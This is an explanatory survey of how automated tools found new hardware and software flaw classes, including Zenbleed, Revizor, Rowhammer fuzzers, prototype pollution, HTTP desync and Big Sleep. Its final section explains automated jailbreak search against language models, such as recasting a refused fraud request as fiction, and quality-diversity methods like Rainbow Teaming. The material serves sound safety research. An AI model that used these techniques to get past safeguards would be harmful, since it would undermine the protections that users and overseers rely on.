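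## Did automated testing of processors and memory chips find new kinds of flaw?

The protocol checkers could explore only actions that someone had written into a model. A real chip can do things no model includes, so testing one might expose a mechanism nobody had thought of. People found the first examples of the two best-known families of hardware flaw: transient-execution attacks such as Spectre, and Rowhammer, in which repeated access to one row of memory flips bits in neighbouring rows. After manufacturers shipped defences, researchers built tools to search for flaws the defences had missed.

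A side channel is a measurable effect of a computation other than its intended output, such as how long it takes. The most useful one here involves the cache. In a technique called Flush+Reload, an attacker removes a piece of shared memory from the cache, waits while the victim runs, and then times reading the memory back. A fast read means the victim used that memory in the meantime. According to *Medusa* (Moghimi, Lipp and colleagues, 2020), attackers before 2018 mostly used processor side channels to learn which addresses a program accessed.

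Transient execution made it possible to steal the data itself through side channels. Spectre exploits the processor's wrong predictions. Meltdown exploits a delay in rejecting a forbidden load (an instruction that reads memory). Before the processor rejects the load, other instructions may use the secret value and leave a trace of it in the cache. In May 2019, researchers disclosed a group of Meltdown-style attacks called microarchitectural data sampling (MDS), which read data that other programs have left in small buffers inside the processor.

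### Transynther and Medusa

Moghimi and colleagues built Transynther, a tool that makes new attacks from parts of old ones. Each test follows the outline of Meltdown. It puts the caches and buffers into some state, performs a load that will fail, and uses the returned byte, *n*, to access the *n*th page of a 256-page array. That page is now in the cache, so Flush+Reload reveals *n*. Transynther chooses the details at random, including the type of load, the address, and unrelated instructions that alter the timing. Some of the addresses had settings that no successful attack had used.

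A victim program kept loading and storing known values, and Transynther counted a test as a leak if the test recovered those values. The researchers filled each buffer with a different letter to help locate the source of a leak, so a leaked "S" pointed to the store buffer. Transynther's only guidance was whether a test leaked.

In about 46,500 two-second tests on three Intel processors, Transynther generated 5,100 pieces of code that leaked data. Automatic classification and manual analysis reduced these to 100 cases with distinct patterns. The 11% success rate is very high for random testing, because each test began close to a working attack. Another 10,000 tests on an AMD processor produced no leak that broke a security guarantee.

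The main discovery was Medusa, an attack that leaks data from write combining, in which the processor gathers several small writes and sends them to memory together. An earlier attack, ZombieLoad, takes data from the same buffer but also collects much irrelevant data. Medusa picks up data only from certain operations, such as bulk copying, so the attacker has much less to search through. Moghimi and colleagues used it to recover a private encryption key from OpenSSL after collecting data for at most seven minutes.

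The researchers call Medusa a variant of ZombieLoad, and applying the three questions from the first section gives the same answer. People had already described the mechanism and built the search from it, and the oracle detected the leak by the planted values. The researchers also concluded from the results that in every known Meltdown-type attack, the failing load takes the first partly matching data it can reach. This explains a known class of attack better, but the researchers reached that conclusion themselves.

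New variants can still matter a great deal to people who rely on a fix. Intel had announced that its Ice Lake processors were unaffected by MDS, but *Data Sampling on MDS-resistant 10th Generation Intel Core (Ice Lake)* (Moghimi, 2020) showed that a variant of an MDS attack worked on them.

### Zenbleed and the serialised program

Processor makers already fuzz their own chips, but Tavis Ormandy, a security researcher at Google, found a bug they had missed and reported it to AMD in May 2023. In *Zenbleed*, he attributes his success to an unusual way of guiding the fuzzer and an unusual oracle.

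He guided his fuzzer with performance counters, which record events inside a processor. A processor has no real equivalent of code coverage, but a change in these counts can indicate that a test has exercised an unfamiliar feature. This feedback led the fuzzer to trigger an obscure optimisation for merging registers, which was one of the conditions needed for the bug.

A crash is not a reliable sign of a processor flaw, because crashing may be the correct response to a random program. Ormandy instead ran each program in two forms. The second contained extra instructions, such as fences, that restrict how far the processor can work ahead or reorder operations. The two forms may run at very different speeds but should produce the same results. If they don't, the processor has executed one of them incorrectly. This expected match between results is a metamorphic relation, like those used to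 test databases.

The mismatch he found came from how some AMD processors clear large registers. The processor keeps the registers' contents in a shared pool of storage, and a table records which storage belongs to which register. To set the upper half of a register to zero, the processor marks that half as zero in the table and releases its storage. If it did this after a wrong guess, it must undo the operation. With precise timing, the affected processors removed the mark even though something else might have reused the storage. The register could then contain another program's data.

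Ormandy compares this to use-after-free, a common software bug in which a program keeps using memory it has released. His attack leaked about 30 kb per second from each core, enough to capture passwords and encryption keys as people logged in. It also worked across virtual machines.

Zenbleed is a stronger candidate for a new kind of failure than Medusa on all three questions. Like Spectre, it depends on a wrong guess by the processor, but a Spectre attacker has to infer the secret from traces in the cache. Zenbleed puts the secret straight into a register, because the processor fails to restore its own state correctly. Ormandy cites no earlier case of this mechanism in a processor. His search wasn't looking for leaks in particular, and the oracle could detect only that two results differed, so people had to work out where the wrong bits came from. The main argument against calling Zenbleed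 a class is that it affects a single generation of AMD processors, Zen 2.

Lenzen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Fuzzilicon*, used Ormandy's oracle and guided the search with feedback from inside the processor. They unlocked a debugging mode on an Intel chip, meant for Intel's engineers, which let them alter the chip's microcode, the internal programs that carry out complicated instructions, to record which parts ran. With this feedback, the fuzzer reached a given level of microcode coverage about eight times faster than without it. All their runs together still reached only 2,867 of the 17,624 microcode addresses they could monitor, or about 16%.

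Fuzzilicon rediscovered µSpectre, a class of flaw that other researchers had found by hand, in which the microcode itself runs ahead on a wrong guess. Lenzen and colleagues write that their tool needed no prior knowledge of µSpectre, but their changes to the microcode can themselves cause the wrong guesses. The rediscovery is therefore better evidence for the oracle, which detects flaws, than for the generator, which produces the tests.

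Their other four findings came from a separate experiment, in which they forced wrong predictions in the microcode and inserted operations that ran before the error was detected. Two were previously unknown vulnerabilities. Writes to certain internal control registers and changes to the processor's stored descriptions of memory segments persisted after the processor had discarded the work that made them. One such register write could switch off every microcode patch, including security fixes. Intel confirmed the attack scenarios but considered existing mitigations sufficient and assigned no CVE numbers. An ordinary attacker can't insert microcode operations, so the danger depends on whether Intel's own microcode ever makes such a write during a wrong prediction.

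These two flaws resemble Zenbleed more than Spectre, because the processor again fails to undo something it should have. One could reasonably call faulty rollback a class of flaw, with examples from both AMD and Intel. But only the first search found it without looking for it. Lenzen and colleagues already knew about Zenbleed and µSpectre when they built theirs, and were looking for effects that outlast a processor's wrong guess.

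### Revizor and the model of expected leaks

Ormandy's oracle would miss Spectre, which leaves a program's results correct. An oracle for Spectre has to look at the cache, but every program leaves some traces there, most of them harmless. Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues (2022), in *Revizor*, dealt with this by writing a contract, a statement of what a processor is allowed to reveal. Their method, model-based relational testing, looks for cases where the processor reveals more:

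1. Generate a short random program from a pool of instructions.
2. Generate a set of inputs, which are starting values for the registers and memory.
3. Run the program on the real processor with each input and record which parts of the cache it used. This record is the hardware trace.
4. Run the same program and inputs on an emulator that follows the contract, and record what the contract lets an attacker see. This is the contract trace.
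5. Report any two inputs that have the same contract trace but different hardware traces.

For every program P, every pair of inputs D and D′, and every hidden starting state C of the processor, a processor that keeps its contract satisfies

Contract(P, D) = Contract(P, D′) ⇒ Attack(P, D, C) = Attack(P, D′, C)

where Attack gives the hardware trace. Revizor never compares a hardware trace directly with a contract trace, so its model can be far simpler than the processor.

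In a simplified version of an example from the same paper, a program reads item x of a table that begins at address 100. If y is less than 10, it also reads item y of a table that begins at address 200. The contract lets an attacker see the addresses of ordinary reads, but nothing from work the processor later discards.

| | x = 10, y = 20 | x = 10, y = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract trace | 110 | 110 |
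| Hardware trace after a wrong guess | 110, 220 | 110, 230 |

Since y is not less than 10, the program should never read the second table. The processor mispredicts the branch and reads it anyway, and the address reveals y. The contract traces match but the hardware traces differ, so Revizor reports a violation, in this case the Spectre vulnerability. If the contract allowed leaks after a mispredicted branch, the contract traces would also contain 220 and 230, so they would no longer match and Revizor would not report the pair.

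Two inputs chosen at random rarely have the same contract trace, so most pairs would be useless. *AMuLeT* (2025), which adapts Revizor to test defences while a processor is still being designed, describes how to avoid this by keeping the parts of an input that affect the contract trace and randomising the rest. The hidden state C is also hard to control, because testers can't set a commercial processor's branch predictor directly. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) explains that Revizor controls C indirectly, since each run leaves the processor in a state that affects the next.

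Oleksenko and colleagues began with a contract under which discarded work reveals nothing, and Revizor found a form of Spectre on an Intel processor within minutes. They then loosened the contract to permit that leak, and Revizor found another known form, in which reads run ahead of earlier writes. When they permitted both, it found a minor new variant in which the duration of certain instructions affected the cache. With other settings, it exposed MDS and a related attack, LVI. Revizor also showed that a write can alter the cache before the processor has committed to it, contrary to an assumption behind two proposed defences.

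The search space is enormous, but Revizor found most of these leaks in under two hours on average. According to the researchers, this is because a leak of this kind shows up in many different programs, and Revizor has to find only one of them.

Even if Revizor had existed in 2017, it might not have discovered Spectre. Its oracle didn't need a description of the attack, but someone would first have had to suspect that work discarded by the processor could reveal secrets and write a contract about it, and hardly anyone did before Spectre became public.

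### Four new leaks from 88 machine-days

The original Revizor ran everything inside the operating system's kernel, so it couldn't test whether data could leak from one virtual machine to another. Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended it to test the boundaries between virtual machines, their host, the kernel and ordinary programs. The tester writes a template with the fixed instructions needed to cross a boundary, and Revizor fills the rest with random code. In one template, a victim virtual machine runs random instructions, control passes through the host, and an attacking virtual machine runs more random instructions while Revizor records what that machine can observe.

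Crossing a boundary makes the measurements noisy, so two traces can differ even if the inputs are identical. The tool therefore repeats the measurements and uses a chi-squared test to estimate whether the two sets come from the same distribution. It starts with 15 measurements per input and goes up to 320 only if the difference persists.

The researchers tested three Intel and three AMD processors for 88 machine-days in total, running almost 30 million programs. They found four new leaks and every known type of leak that could appear in their setup. There were only two false positives, which is few for an oracle that doesn't specify the cause of a failure.

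Two of the new leaks are serious:

- On a Zen 4 processor from AMD, one virtual machine could read another's memory a bit at a time, provided the victim had recently used it.
- On the same processor, an ordinary program could read data from roughly the last 32 writes, including writes by the kernel.

The other two let ordinary programs read registers that should have been off limits. One exposes a value that is usually just the processor's identification number, and the other exposes part of the processor's configuration. Intel had already documented the first on its own processors, but AMD had claimed that its processors were immune to leaks of this type. AMD doesn't plan to fix either flaw, because it doesn't consider the exposed information sensitive.

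The researchers did not know what caused the leak between virtual machines when they wrote their paper. AMD's *Technical Guidance for Mitigating Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025) attributes both serious leaks to what it calls a false completion. The processor starts instructions that depend on a load, on the assumption that the load will finish quickly. If the load then fails to finish, those instructions receive invalid data, which may belong to another program. The processor later repeats the load and every instruction that depended on it.

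An attacker can't read this data by the usual transient-execution methods, because an instruction that receives it won't fetch anything or change the cache. The data can only change how long other instructions take. Revizor was measuring memory accesses through the cache, but it could detect the leak because the randomly generated program that exposed it contained a race. After the first load, the program made two writes that were bound to fail, then a read that left a trace only if it ran before the processor had dealt with the failures. Whether it did depended on the victim's bit, so the program in effect turned a difference in timing into a trace that Revizor could detect.

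AMD calls Transient Scheduler Attacks "a new class of speculative side channels", but it seems fairest to call them a new mechanism within the broad family of transient execution attacks. AMD's label is defensible, since false completions appear to be a new cause and the usual methods can't exploit them. But the attacks have much in common with MDS, in which a failed load also passes on leftover data from inside the processor. AMD's remedy uses VERW, the instruction that already clears buffers against some MDS attacks, though it needs new microcode to work here. AMD has also found the problem in only one of its processor families, in two different parts of the chip.

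The researchers built the search to find leaks across boundaries and had never heard of false completions. The oracle detected the leak, and AMD's engineers worked out its cause. Of the processor discoveries in this section, this one and Zenbleed come closest to an automated search finding a new kind of failure.

### How far from known attacks did the searches go?

A sceptic could reply that even this search stayed close to known attacks. Each of its settings recreated conditions in which at least one known leak could occur. The leak from the kernel appeared under the setting for Meltdown, in which Revizor redirects some of the attacker's reads to kernel memory. The 2022 version also decided when to try more complicated programs by counting instruction patterns that the researchers expected to cause leaks. Oleksenko and colleagues themselves make this criticism of Transynther, saying it cannot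 find entirely new types of leak because it looks only for Meltdown and MDS.

The criticism applies much more to Revizor's generator than to its oracle. Transynther detects a leak only if a test modelled on Meltdown recovers planted values. Revizor uses a model of expected leakage and reports any measurable difference the model doesn't predict, whatever the cause. When the researchers recreated the conditions for Meltdown, Revizor found false completions. A search can therefore start near a known attack and still find an unfamiliar mechanism if its oracle is broad enough.

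Three limits remain. First, the tool can detect only leaks that affect what it measures, which in the 2025 campaign was the addresses a program touched in the cache. It would miss a leak that affected only power consumption. Second, the tool does not flag a new leak if the model permits the information that the leak reveals. The contract for this campaign allows an attacker to learn which addresses the victim reads, so a new mechanism that revealed only those addresses would pass as expected behaviour. Third, a known leak can hide a new one, because each test stops at its first violation. The researchers therefore applied patches, where they had them, and ran the tests again. For example, when they removed kernel memory from the attacker's view to prevent Meltdown, they found that MDS still leaked.

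The third limit is that the campaign left out attacks in which one program trains another's branch predictor, and its default pool of instructions had no indirect jumps, which take their destination from a register or memory. The researchers also warn that their runs may have been too short to find every leak. When they used new random seeds to repeat the tests that had found violations, the tool missed the violation 4% of the time.

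### Rowhammer after target row refresh

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. The charge leaks, so the memory refreshes every row many times a second. If a program accesses one row often enough between refreshes, the disturbance can drain cells in neighbouring rows and flip their bits. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that these flips occurred in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A year later, Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien of Google took control of a computer by flipping bits this way in the tables that set which memory a program may use.

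Manufacturers responded with target row refresh (TRR), in which the chip monitors for rows that a program accesses unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. Vendors sold the next generation of memory, DDR4, as safe from Rowhammer but kept the details of TRR secret.

Suppose a chip can track only four rows at a time. A classic attack repeatedly accesses the two rows on either side of its target, and the chip tracks both. An attack that accesses ten rows overflows the tracker, so the chip may not refresh some of their neighbours early. Real trackers differ between manufacturers, and an attacker doesn't know how large they are or when they sample.

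In 2020, Pietro Frigo and colleagues published TRRespass, a fuzzer that searches for memory access patterns that overwhelm TRR. They had first studied some modules with special hardware and learned that accessing many rows could defeat the protection. TRRespass randomly varied the number of rows and their positions. It found bit flips on 13 of 42 DDR4 modules, including modules from each of the three main manufacturers.

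TRRespass can only generate patterns in which every attacking row gets the same number of accesses. If a chip always samples at a certain moment, an attacker would like to access a harmless decoy row at that moment and the real attacking rows the rest of the time, which a uniform pattern can't do. Blacksmith, which Patrick Jattke and colleagues published in 2022, can generate such patterns because it gives each group of rows its own frequency (how often the accesses recur), phase (when they start) and amplitude (how many accesses come in a burst). It flipped bits on all 40 DDR4 modules it was tested on. TRRespass wasn't tested on an identical set of modules, so the success rates aren't strictly comparable, but the larger search space clearly made a great difference.

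Both fuzzers were designed to find only Rowhammer, a flaw described years earlier, and what they found were variants of it. Their oracle is very reliable because it writes known data to memory and checks whether any of it has changed. It would detect a bit flip from any cause, but the generators produced only patterns of rapid memory access.

People had to do more of the work again with DDR5, the next generation of memory. Researchers at ETH Zurich and Google found that existing patterns did not work on DDR5 modules from SK Hynix, the largest maker of memory chips. They reverse-engineered the chips' protection and learned that it sampled some refresh intervals less closely than others, in a cycle far longer than earlier patterns had covered. They then designed Phoenix (2025), another variant of the earlier attacks, with patterns that span 128 or 2,608 refresh intervals and correct themselves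 when they fall out of step. It flipped bits on all 15 modules they tested and took control of a computer in as little as 109 seconds. A random search could in principle produce such a pattern, but is unlikely to without knowing how long the cycle is or how to stay synchronised with it.

People also found the more unusual failure in memory. In 2023, Haocong Luo and colleagues showed that keeping a row open for a long time flips bits in neighbouring rows, with far fewer accesses than Rowhammer needs. This effect, which they called RowPress, mostly affects different cells from Rowhammer. TRRespass and Blacksmith varied which rows they accessed and when, but were not designed to vary how long a row stayed open.

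## When people discover a class first, what do tools add?

In security research, people often find and explain a flaw, then someone writes the explanation into a tool, and the tool finds many more cases. This happened with Rowhammer, where the tool was a fuzzer. The tool can also be an oracle or a query that searches source code.

Much of this work is variant analysis, or starting from a known vulnerability and looking for similar ones. Stone (2022), writing for Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for unknown vulnerabilities, lists several methods. Researchers can search for the same pattern elsewhere, examine the faulty component more thoroughly, or find out why fuzzers missed the bug and change the fuzzers.

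### Prototype pollution

A JavaScript object is a collection of named values called properties. If a program asks an object for a property it doesn't have, JavaScript looks for it on the object's prototype, another object that supplies defaults. Most objects share the same root prototype, which leads to this behaviour, adapted from an example by Shcherbakov, Balliu and Staicu (2022), in *Silent Spring*:

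```
const a = {};
const b = {};
a.__proto__.x = 42;
console.log(b.x);      // prints 42
```

Nobody gave b a property called x. The third line put x on the shared prototype, so b now appears to have it too.

JavaScript programmers had long used the term "prototype pollution" for libraries adding their own functions to basic objects, according to NorthSec's *Prototype pollution attacks in NodeJS applications*. They considered it bad practice because it made programs behave unexpectedly. In 2018 the security researcher Olivier Arteau asked what would happen if an attacker made such additions, and showed that many libraries for Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers, allowed it. At first the attack seemed useful mainly for crashing programs, according to a GitNation talk description.

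Shcherbakov and colleagues turned the mechanism into a query for CodeQL, GitHub's tool for searching source code. In plain words, the query asks for any place where outside input chooses a property of an object and the program then writes to whatever it got back:

```
p = obj[name];
p[key] = value;
```

The query labels `name` as "input" because an attacker may control it. Reading a property with such a name could return the root prototype, so the query labels `p` as "proto". It reports any assignment to a property of a value labeled "proto". If `name` is `__proto__`, `key` is `x` and `value` is `42`, these two lines do the same thing as the earlier example.

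The researchers developed the query on 100 packages with known flaws, repeatedly improving how it followed data through the code. The version they chose for real applications found 93% of the known flaws, and 40% of its reports were correct. Two existing CodeQL queries found 42% and 21%. The 93% partly reflects the tuning, since the researchers measured it on the same packages, but a related version also found 95% of the flaws in a separate set of 19.

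Pollution does little harm unless other code, called a gadget, reads the polluted property. *GHunter* (Cornelissen, Shcherbakov and Balliu, 2024) gives the example of a program that fetches a user's record over the network. The program doesn't set a request method, so the request defaults to GET, which only reads. If an attacker has given the root prototype a *method* property with the value DELETE, the same code deletes the record.

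Shcherbakov and colleagues found 11 gadgets in Node.js that any application running on it might trigger. They also examined 15 popular applications and built eight attacks by hand against three of them, each running code of the attacker's choice. Anecdotal evidence already suggested that prototype pollution could let attackers run their own code, so the tools confirmed a suspicion about the class.

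GHunter then searched much more widely. It ran the test suites of Node.js and its rival Deno, recorded which properties the code looked for but didn't find, and planted marked values under those names. It reported a candidate if a marked value reached sensitive code or caused a crash. Cornelissen and colleagues spent 28 hours checking 719 candidates and confirmed 123 gadgets, 56 in Node.js and 67 in Deno. Deno's designers had prioritized security and removed the `__proto__` property, but attackers can reach the prototype in other ways. These results give a good idea of how common gadgets are, which Arteau's first cases could not. The developers of both systems consider gadgets outside their current threat model, which is defensible because a gadget is harmless until an application lets an attacker pollute the prototype.

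Cornelissen and colleagues also compared earlier fixes with guidelines they had drawn up, and found that one application had fixed a gadget incorrectly, so an attacker could still run code remotely. They did this variant analysis without a tool.

### HTTP desync

Large websites usually have a front-end server that receives visitors' requests and passes them to a back-end server, one after another, over a shared connection. The back-end uses each request's stated length to tell where it ends. Kettle's *HTTP Desync Attacks* describes a harmless request that states two lengths, 6 and 5, and contains the text `12345G`. The front-end uses the first length and forwards all six characters. The back-end uses the second, stops after the 5, and treats the G as the start of the next request. If the next visitor's request begins with POST, the back-end reads GPOST and probably returns an unknown-method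 error. An attacker would replace the G with more harmful text.

The security company Watchfire described HTTP request smuggling in June 2005. Segal's announcement, *A new whitepaper by Watchfire* (2005), already attributes the attack to differences in how two systems read the same request, and lists web cache poisoning and session hijacking among its consequences. Klein, one of the attack's four inventors, writes in *HTTP Request Smuggling in 2020* (2020) that not much happened for almost a decade afterwards. Régis Leroy revived interest in 2015, and Kettle took up the subject in 2019.

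Kettle blames the neglect on the attack's reputation for difficulty and collateral damage. Sending a suspect request and checking whether the next one gets a strange reply is risky on a busy site, because the next request may belong to a real visitor. His tool sends a request that leaves a vulnerable back-end waiting for data the front-end never forwards. The delay reveals the disagreement between the two servers with almost no risk to anyone else. The research earned over $70,000 in bug bounties, fourteen years after Watchfire had published the idea. Akamai, a large content delivery network, deployed a fix about 48 hours after his presentation, but within a month Kettle had devised further techniques, as he reports in *HTTP Desync Attacks: what happened next*.

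Most earlier attacks tampered with the two headers that determine a request's length. *T-Reqs* (Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) introduces a fuzzer that generates requests from a grammar, mutates any part of them, and compares how two servers handle the result. The fuzzer found new variants of the 2005 failure. According to The Daily Swig, the team tested ten popular server and proxy technologies in pairs, and co-author Kaan Onarlioglu described the outcome as "a laundry list of brand new vulnerabilities".

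T-Reqs looked for disagreements only in the body of a request. *Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) removed that restriction and used code coverage to guide the search. It lists the changes each of six proxies makes to a request before forwarding it, discards those that all six make, and groups the rest by which proxies made them. The researchers then reviewed the groups by hand, starting with the smallest. This is a sensible way to handle a loose oracle, because a change that few proxies make is more likely to be interesting. They used the disagreements they found to smuggle requests, poison caches and bypass access controls.

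By 2025, defences had made the older tests unreliable. Kettle's *HTTP/1.1 Must Die* explains that firewalls had learned to block the known test requests, so a scan could fail on a site that was still vulnerable. He therefore built a tool that looks for the underlying disagreement, an approach that Daniel Thacher had presented in 2021. In one case it sent four versions of the Host header, which names the website a visitor wants:

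| Header sent | Response |
|---|---|
| Host | 200 (success) |
| Xost, a meaningless name | 503 (unavailable) |
| Host with a space in front | 400 (bad request) |
| Xost with a space in front | 503 (unavailable) |

The third header should have produced the same response as the first if both servers had accepted it, or the same response as the second if both had ignored it. The response matched neither, which is strong evidence that one server recognised the header and the other didn't. The tool can detect this disagreement without information about which server is wrong or whether anyone has ever used a leading space in an attack.

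In the same research, a tool turned up a sub-class that its author couldn't yet recognise. In a 0.CL desync, the front-end overlooks the stated length and assumes the request has no body, while the back-end waits for one. Both servers wait until one times out, so researchers widely regarded this as impossible to exploit. Kettle realised he needed a page the back-end would answer without waiting. On a Microsoft web server, he could get one by requesting a file called "con", a name that Windows reserves. The back-end then treated the start of the next visitor's request as the missing body and answered with "400 Bad Request".

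Kettle had seen so many unexplained responses of this kind over six years that he had made his tool report them as "Mystery 400". He now realised that probably all of them were exploitable. The tool had flagged the responses, but a person who knew about an old Windows quirk had to work out what they meant.

People have also continued to extend the class without such hints. Kettle's *Browser-Powered Desync Attacks* (2022) showed how to launch the attack from a victim's own browser, which exposed websites with only one server. In APNIC's *Browser-powered desync attacks* (2022), he describes the four separate vulnerabilities that led him to it. In a case from the 2025 paper, Wannes Verwimp found a flaw inside Cloudflare's network by persisting with an attack that a cache should have blocked. The flaw exposed more than 24 million websites.

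### Old bugs in new attacks

Attackers do variant analysis too. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its maker has fixed it. Stone counted 18 zero-days detected and disclosed in 2022 by 15 June, and at least nine were variants of already-patched bugs. Four were variants of zero-days used in 2021. For the full year, Security Affairs' *In 2022, more than 40% of zero-day exploits used in the wild* gives 17 variants out of 41 zero-days.

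Some of the fixes had blocked only the route that the first attack took. On iPhones, for example, Apple had dealt with a buffer overflow by checking that a size was not too large, but had not checked whether it was too small. Other fixes were later undone. The developers of WebKit, Apple's browser engine, fixed a bug in 2013 and accidentally brought it back in 2016, and attackers were exploiting it in 2022. Stone concluded that better patches and regression tests, which check that old bugs stay fixed, could have prevented at least half of the zero-days in the first six months.

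These figures cover only the attacks that somebody caught. The other 24 zero-days of 2022 weren't necessarily new kinds of failure, because Stone counted a bug as a variant only if it was closely related to a particular earlier one. An ordinary buffer overflow in new code wouldn't count as a variant.

A main reason Project Zero and Google DeepMind built Big Sleep, a language-model agent, was that variants of earlier bugs kept appearing. Google Project Zero (2024) argues that variant analysis suits current models better than open-ended research because it starts from a definite theory: "This was a previous bug; there is probably another similar one somewhere".

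In its first large test, the team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database engine, and asked it to look for related problems that remained. One run started from a change to how SQLite handles conditions in queries. The agent's first test case needed an extension that wasn't installed, so it switched to a built-in feature called generate_series, and eventually crashed the program with one line:

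```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite numbers a table's columns from zero but uses −1 to mean the row's own identifier. The code for generate_series didn't allow for −1, so it subtracted one, got −2, and tried to write two places before the start of an array. A debugging check stopped the agent's copy, but a build without that check would have corrupted memory, probably in a way that an attacker could exploit. The developers fixed the bug the same day, before it reached an official release.

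The bug was only loosely related to the change the agent started from, so this kind of seed doesn't limit the agent to close variants. But the bug was still a write outside an array, a class that Miller and colleagues had found in Unix programs 35 years earlier, and the oracle was a crash.

The comparison with fuzzing doesn't clearly favor the agent. OSS-Fuzz had missed the bug because its harness left out generate_series. When the team ran AFL on a suitable version, AFL did not find the bug in 150 CPU-hours, but it works poorly on text formats such as SQL. The team thought a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as the agent.

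In 2025 Big Sleep found another SQLite flaw, in which an integer overflow could let an attacker read past the end of an array. According to TechRepublic, Google's threat intelligence team had already seen signs that attackers were preparing to use an unknown bug, but the team couldn't identify it. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled such an attack. This was a more impressive defence than the first find, but the kind of bug was again familiar, and people had warned that one existed.

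### Do people always come first?

In several cases, however, the tool came first. Random characters crashed csh before Miller and colleagues understood the format-string mistake that caused the crash. Ormandy's fuzzer triggered Zenbleed, and Revizor detected AMD's false completions, before anyone had explained either. An adversarial program trained to beat a superhuman Go program exploited a weakness that human players had not noticed. Kettle's HTTP Terminator, the language-model system from the first section, proposed desync triggers that he would have passed over.

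So the claim is false if it means that a person always encounters the failure first. It holds up better as a claim about who explains the failure first. With csh, Zenbleed and the false completions, people had to work out the mechanism before anyone could search for more failures of the same kind.

The exceptions also had an oracle that could detect the failure before anyone understood it, while desync and prototype pollution did not. A fuzzer that monitored a single web server for crashes in 2004 would have recorded a desync request as a normal run, and a JavaScript engine that prints 42 in the example above is following the language's rules.

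## How do open-ended searches for failures in language models work?

In most automated searches for failures in a language model, the generator is an attacker model, and the oracle is a judge model that scores the replies of the target, the model under test. Suppose the attacker must get the target to give advice on defrauding pensioners, and the judge rates replies from 0 (harmless) to 10. The target refuses the first prompt, and the judge scores the refusal 0. The attacker receives the refusal and the score, rewrites the request as a scene in a crime novel, and gets a vague answer that scores 4. The attacker keeps revising the prompt until a reply scores above a threshold or the budget runs out.

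Some researchers instruct an existing model to act as the attacker. Others train a model to attack, using the judge's score as the reward, as Ethan Perez and colleagues did in 2022. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacker that learns through self-play and acknowledges that people may find classes of attack it did not consider.

In several of these systems, a person has to name every harm the attacker should aim for. An attacker that only tries to raise its score also tends to settle on a few tricks that work. Quality-diversity search is meant to help with both problems. It keeps the best solution found for each of many distinct behaviours, whereas an ordinary search keeps one best solution overall. Researchers used it to design robots years before anyone tried it on language models.

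### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

In 2011, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley described novelty search, which ignores performance and rewards a solution only for behaving differently from earlier ones. It can beat an ordinary search when the route to a good solution leads through bad ones. For example, a robot rewarded for getting closer to a maze's exit may get stuck in a dead end next to it, but rewarding the robot for reaching new places will eventually lead it out of the dead end.

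The novelty of a solution x is its mean distance to the k most similar behaviours seen so far, n₁ to nₖ:

novelty(x) = (1/k) × [d(x, n₁) + d(x, n₂) + … + d(x, nₖ)]

Someone has to choose the distance d. Suppose a search compares a language model's replies by length, with k = 2, and has already collected replies of 10, 20, 30 and 100 words. A reply of 25 words is 5 words away from each of its two nearest neighbours, so its novelty is 5. A reply of 70 words is 30 away from one and 40 from the other, so its novelty is 35 and it ranks higher. If the 25-word reply contained a stranger's home address, its novelty would still be 5, because d measures only length.

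Novelty search copes badly with very large spaces of behaviour, and it doesn't try to make any of its solutions good. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced an algorithm that looks for both variety and quality. MAP-Elites works like this:

1. The user chooses a performance measure and a few descriptors, which are features for telling solutions apart. For robots, performance might be speed, and the descriptors height and weight.
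2. The user divides each descriptor into ranges, which together form a grid.
3. The algorithm generates some random solutions and places each in the cell that matches its descriptors. If two land in the same cell, it keeps the better one.
4. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of the solution there.
5. It measures the copy's performance and descriptors. If the matching cell is empty or holds a worse solution, the copy goes in. Otherwise the algorithm discards it. Steps 4 and 5 then repeat.

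The result is a map with the fastest tall, heavy robot in one cell and the fastest short, light one in another. Some cells may stay empty because no robot of that height and weight can exist or because the search failed to find one.

The same algorithm can be applied to prompts. In this example, the rows of the grid are three kinds of harm, the columns are three styles of attack, and the performance measure is a judge's score from 0 to 10. The grid starts with three prompts.

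| | Role play | Slang | Misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 4 | empty, then 2 after round 1 | empty |
| Violence | empty | empty | 5 |
| Privacy | empty | 3, then 7 after round 2 | empty |

In round 1, the algorithm picks the role-play prompt about fraud and alters it. The new prompt is a request in slang and scores only 2, but its cell is empty, so the algorithm keeps it. In round 2, the algorithm picks this weak prompt and alters it again. The result asks for private data in slang and scores 7, so it replaces the prompt that scored 3.

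A search that kept only its single best prompt would have discarded the one that scored 2, and so could not have reached the score of 7 by this route. Mouret and Clune cite evidence that this happens in practice, and that searching all the cells together gives better solutions than searching each one separately.

MAP-Elites uses a fixed grid partly for convenience. A related method, novelty search with local competition, lets groups of similar solutions form during the search. According to *Data-Efficient Exploration, Optimization, and Modeling of Diverse Designs through Surrogate-Assisted Illumination* (2017), those groups are uneven and vary between runs, whereas the boundaries in MAP-Elites stay fixed.

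### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) say that *Rainbow Teaming* was the first use of quality-diversity search to attack language models. Their grid crosses ten risk categories, such as self-harm and criminal planning, with ten attack styles, such as role play and appeals to authority. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

Rainbow Teaming uses a language model, called the mutator, to alter prompts. MAP-Elites makes a change and then measures which cell the result belongs in, but Rainbow Teaming chooses the cell (a risk category and a style) first. For example, it might tell the mutator to turn a role-play prompt about criminal planning into a misspelled prompt about fraud. The mutator changes the risk category first and then the style, guided by examples that the researchers wrote by hand for each style. Choosing the cell in advance removes the need for a classifier,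 which could make mistakes, and stops the mutator from neglecting whole categories. It also lets the search concentrate on cells where its prompts are still weak.

The judge compares the target's replies to the new prompt and to the prompt already in the cell, and picks the more unsafe reply. Samvelyan and colleagues prefer this to a numerical score because a score can't distinguish a better prompt from one that already has full marks. They also reject any new prompt whose wording is too close to its parent's, which removes about a quarter of new prompts. Without this filter, the success rate rises from 92% to 99%, but the prompts become much more alike because the search reuses a good prompt in many cells.

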